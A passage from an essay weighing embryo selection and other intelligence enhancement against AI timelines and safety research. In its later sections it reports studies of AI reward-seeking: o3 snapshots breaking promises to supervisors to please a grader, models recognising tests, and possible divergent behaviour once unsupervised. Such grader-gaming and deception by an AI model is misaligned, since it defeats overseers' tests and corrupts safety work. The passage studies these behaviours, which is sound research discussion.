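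Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the possible gains in a 2014 paper, which is the origin of the figures in *Superintelligence*. The gain depends on how many embryos there are and on how much of the variation in IQ the score can predict. Siblings differ genetically by about half as much as the general population does, measured as variance, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore roughly

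gain = *k* × 15 × √(*r*²/2),

where *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group usually exceeds the average. For five embryos *k* is about 1.16, for ten 1.54 and for a hundred 2.51. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a score that predicts half the variation. Real scores predict far less.

| Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
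|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 per cent | 3.9 points | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 per cent | 2.8 points | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Even the estimates in the lower rows are somewhat high, because scores partly reflect differences between families in the general population, such as wealth, which don't help anyone choose between siblings. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, with the scores then available, the top-scoring embryo would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average of its siblings. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nucleus Genomics was offering embryo tests that included IQ predictions for about $6,000, and Herasight for up to $50,000. The geneticist Shai Carmi, a coauthor of the 2019 study, told the newspaper that choosing an embryo this way might add three or four points on average.

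If a whole generation gained 3.5 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would roughly double. That might matter for Bostrom's question, but Yudkowsky and Soares want people smarter than today's smartest, and one round of selection won't reliably produce them. Benson-Tilsen therefore looks to stronger methods, such as repeated gene editing or iterated embryo selection. In iterated selection, scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those, and select again, so that several generations pass in the laboratory before a child is born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 points.

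The necessary stem-cell techniques are unfinished. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that very large gains were perhaps five to eight years away, and that existing genetic variation could in principle yield a predicted IQ of around 1,700. That figure assumes that thousands of small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived. Benson-Tilsen is more cautious and expects safety to limit the gains to a few standard deviations, since pushing any trait too far is likely to damage health.

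### The children would arrive late

A child selected as an embryo at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 22 in 2049. One commenter on *New cause area* allows 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child could work as a researcher. If the stronger methods also take five to eight years to develop, the wait is 25 to 33 years, plus however long it takes for many parents to adopt them.

Many forecasters now expect advanced AI long before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. By this they mean roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Later the same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of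 "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent. These milestones fall short of superintelligence, but even if both arrive twenty years later than forecast, a child selected today would barely have finished university.

A method that worked on adults would avoid most of this delay, but none is close. Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, describes an obstacle called Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already, so any change still available is likely to have drawbacks or to be one that evolution couldn't have made. Genetic selection gets around this by selecting much more strongly than nature does. Brain implants and drugs need better designs than evolution's, and nobody has one that clearly works.

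Benson-Tilsen adds practical reasons for pessimism about enhancing adults. Geneticists can learn from large numbers of people who already carry different variants, whereas a brain implant trial produces one result per volunteer after months or years. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood–brain barrier make it difficult to deliver anything to them on a large scale. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would improve human reasoning. He thinks adult enhancement would probably take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

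Removing lead from the environment is a cheaper way to raise children's IQ. A commenter on *New cause area* claims it costs less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be excellent, but says that lead can be removed only once and that he wants many more exceptionally able people. Other commenters object that genetic enhancement risks a return of eugenics, and that its advocates will have no control over how governments use it. He answers that parents should make the choices and that access should be cheap and universal. Universal access would take longer to arrange than a programme for a few people.

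### Forty years instead of fifty

One of Benson-Tilsen's two replies to the timing objection is that AI may take longer than forecasters think. In 2026 he argued that current systems owe most of their abilities to human data, remain worse than people at forming new concepts, and speed up coding more than the research that matters most. The last claim has become harder to defend. Lifland and colleagues rely on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. Even the low end of METR's wide range, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, is an increase.

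He also replies that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AI will probably come first. In *New cause area*, he says having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 might cut existential risk by "like a percentage point or something". The benefit is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between those two dates. Elsewhere he illustrates this by assuming a constant 5 or 10 per cent chance of AGI each year. The table adds a lower and a higher figure.

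| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 5 per cent | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10 per cent | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20 per cent | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

Whether hastening cognitive enhancement would help depends heavily on the chance that AI takes more than four decades to arrive. If AI is unlikely to take more than a few years, hastening enhancement would achieve almost nothing.

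Benson-Tilsen also assumes that AGI kills everyone if it arrives before the way out, and that the way out works completely. If AGI had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and enhanced people had a 50 per cent chance of finding a solution, the one-point benefit would shrink to about a quarter of a point. He concedes that some of the background assumptions are "rather questionable".

He leaves out any effect of the enhanced people on AI itself, the subject of his own list of objections. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 5 per cent, other methods would make the world safe in year 50, and enhanced people starting work in year 30 would make it safe by year 40. If they doubled the yearly chance of AGI to 10 per cent during those ten years, the probability of avoiding catastrophe would be 7.5 per cent, slightly below the 7.7 per cent without them.

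Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would still be a very large benefit, and few people work on enhancement. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third trying to speed up enhancement. He also warns that a pause would be wasted if nobody used it to prepare a lasting solution. But even if AI is close, his main hope is a pause, and the table shows why. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the world has a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching year 40 without it, however good the enhancement programme is. A pause that cut the yearly chance to 1 per cent would raise that to 67 per cent.

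## Evidence on the points where the views part

A pause would give safety researchers more time, but how much enhancement would help them depends on what limits their work. Bostrom expected safety research to depend less on experiments than capability research does, and so to gain more from extra intelligence. If safety researchers also spend much of their time on experiments, extra intelligence should help both fields about equally. Bostrom would then lose one of his two reasons for thinking enhancement better than neutral, and Muehlhauser's worry about general acceleration would count for more.

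### Insight and experiment in safety research

Much safety research is now experimental. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training teaches an AI model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader gives high scores to what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that follows the developers.

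The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

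A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found the same trend, on average, across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks.

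Designing this experiment took insight, because if the researchers had simply told the model what the grader wanted, it might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. But nobody could have worked out the size of the effect by reasoning alone, or measured it in o3 before OpenAI built o3. Safety researchers who work this way have to wait for capability researchers to build the models, and then for their own results.

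Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. If experiments take up the same share of time in safety and capability research, both fields gain equally from enhancement and the balance between them doesn't change. On this point alone, the growth of experimental safety research makes enhancement look neutral rather than harmful.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that experiments on present models may miss the problems of far stronger ones. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. A model that seeks its grader's approval should do well on safety tests, because tests have graders, but might behave quite differently once nobody was grading it or able to correct it. Some models recognised the researchers' setup as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that. To predict what a much stronger model would do without supervision, researchers need theory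 as well as test results. Bostrom's premise may still hold for that part of the work, though nobody knows how large a part it is.

His premise also requires that extra ability still matters among people who are already very able. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, a 2008 paper by the psychologists Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, followed 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent of ability for more than 25 years. By age 13, they had all taken the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores were more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent.

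Ability still predicts research output among people far more able than an ordinary graduate. Ambition or a stronger interest in mathematics might explain some of the pattern, and counts of papers and patents are a poor guide to who has the rare ideas Bostrom had in mind. The study also gives no reason to think safety research would gain more than capability research, since inventors seem to benefit from extra ability too.

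### Whether abler people see the danger

Bostrom's other reason was that smarter people would be more likely to take the control problem seriously. Wei Dai, who in 2011 had proposed producing many more people like von Neumann, raised a problem with this in a 2026 comment on Benson-Tilsen's list of objections. Millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Wei Dai thought that ten years earlier this could have been because they had never thought about the risk, but that this explanation no longer works. Wei Dai inferred that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Enhancement might then create harder strategic problems without making people much better at solving them.

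Wei Dai first estimated that there were about 11 million such people, assuming a worldwide average IQ of 100. Benson-Tilsen objected that this average was too high and that some national figures were unreliable. Wei Dai then made several more estimates with the help of AI models, including one of only a million, and arrived at roughly six or seven million.

Testing this argument requires comparing people with IQs above 145 with everyone else. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and 1,000 of them have IQs above 145. That is only one in 6,000 of the six million people with IQs that high. But the other 2,000 come from a world population of about eight billion, so a person above 145 would be more than 600 times as likely as anyone else to work on AI safety. High ability clearly isn't enough to lead people into the field, but it could make them far more likely to enter it. It probably also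 makes them far more likely to build AI, and we can't tell from these numbers which effect is larger.

Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence belongs with wisdom, deep philosophical ability and skill at organising large groups. He thinks each of these requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have the other traits would achieve much more if they were also smarter, but people who lack them would need a lot of extra intelligence to make up for it. On this view, enhancement is still valuable, but so is finding out how parents and culture could encourage the other traits.

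Suppose one in a thousand people with an IQ above 145 also has the other traits a good strategist needs. Six million people with IQs that high would include 6,000 good strategists, and a ninefold increase in the group would raise that number to 54,000. The number of able people without good strategic judgement would also grow ninefold. The increase would help if a few thousand more good strategists could persuade governments or set up the right institutions, but not if the outcome depends on what most able people choose to do.

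In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Either good general judgement does not lead people to see the danger, or the danger is smaller than the experts believe. The tournament may also have attracted experts who were already worried.

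Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

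Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would produce the foresight Bostrom wanted. Foreseeing rapid progress doesn't necessarily lead to restraint either, since the leaders whose forecasts Todd scored were running companies that build AI.

### Whether anyone can steer the gain

If enhancement doesn't favour safety by itself, somebody might direct it towards safety. Muehlhauser's idea of a technique that only safety researchers use would have a large effect if it worked. In the earlier illustration, making only safety researchers 50 per cent more productive raises the safety work done before AI arrives from 60 units to 90, or to 75 if the technique leaks after ten years and everyone starts using it.

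One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that safety organisations could pay for their staff to use genetic selection and raise the children to care about safe AI. But the children might choose another career or join an AI company.

Benson-Tilsen assumes open access partly because clinics already offer embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease. The public has a strong claim to equal access to a method with such wide uses, and withholding it would cause justified conflict. He also considers open access the harder test. If enhancement would reduce existential risk even when careless people can have it, the case for it does not depend on selecting the right users.

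In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues elaborated on the principle of differential technological development. They distinguish between safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do, and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, a method for detecting deception in AI models is a safety technology, and better protection for computer networks is a defensive one.

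Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter people will supply the cures and cheap energy that AI companies promise, which could make enhancement a substitute for AI. But the same people could design safety methods, network defences or more powerful AI, so whether enhancement counts as a substitute doesn't determine whether it deserves support.

Nielsen thinks the effect of brain–computer interfaces probably depends on decisions people make during development, such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether companies or governments could use them to influence thought. He recommends that independent groups keep reassessing whether a technology reduces risk. This would be difficult with embryo selection, because no one could see what the children did with their abilities until they were adults.

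He also explains why buyers are unlikely to steer enhancement toward safer AI. Markets make products safer when they harm customers quickly and visibly. The Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or falls on everyone. Parents have strong reasons to demand a procedure that is safe for their child, but hardly any reason to ask how it might affect the development of AI.

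### When AI supplies the added intelligence

Bostrom's remarks also cover non-biological ways of improving thought, and AI systems now provide one. People can use these systems without waiting for a new generation of children, and a company can decide which of its researchers use its best models and how much computing power they get. In principle, AI companies could therefore favour safety research in a way that a fertility clinic could not.

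The main evidence on capability research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on staff and computing power, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

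The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. The team had found no clear bottlenecks.

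Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three.

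Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour, because ideas become harder to find, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

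These figures support half of Bostrom's premise. Experiments do seem to hold capability research back, since roughly ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress. If AI also multiplied safety researchers' labour by ten, purely theoretical safety work would speed up tenfold and work that depended equally on labour and experiments would speed up about threefold, so both would speed up more than capability research.

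But AI may help safety researchers less. If it triples their labour and half their progress depends on experiments, safety work speeds up by a factor of about 1.7. Capability progress still doubles, so the 60 units in the earlier illustration fall to 52. On these assumptions, safety researchers' labour would have to quadruple for them to keep pace.

AI can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce a specific fault in a small AI model, such as deception or excessive agreement with the user. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

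For comparison, the team collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

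The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing results. Their top score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. They left out problems such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot reliably judge, which is much closer to what Bostrom meant by the control problem.

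*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* says that how much research safe models can automate depends mostly on whether the work is conceptual or empirical, and that empirical work is easier to automate. If so, the theoretical nature of safety research, which Bostrom thought would help it, may be a disadvantage when the extra intelligence comes from AI. AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the power of quantum computers, so they can supply theoretical insight too. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has an equivalent test for whether a theory of safe AI rests on the right assumptions.

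None of these studies measures AI's help to safety and capability research on the same scale. A survey that METR (2026) published in May gives a slight hint. Participants' median estimate was that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. METR's own staff, who assess the risks of AI, reported the smallest gains of any group. But METR suspects that its staff were more cautious because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A proper comparison would time safety and capability teams on similar projects, with and without AI.

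AI assistance also has a risk that human enhancement largely avoids. If training teaches models to seek a grader's approval, an AI doing safety research may produce work that looks right to its assessors but isn't. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with hidden tests and a second AI that inspected the code, which was possible because they could measure success. Capability researchers can usually measure success too, but safety researchers often can't, and they have the least protection against convincing mistakes on their hardest problems.
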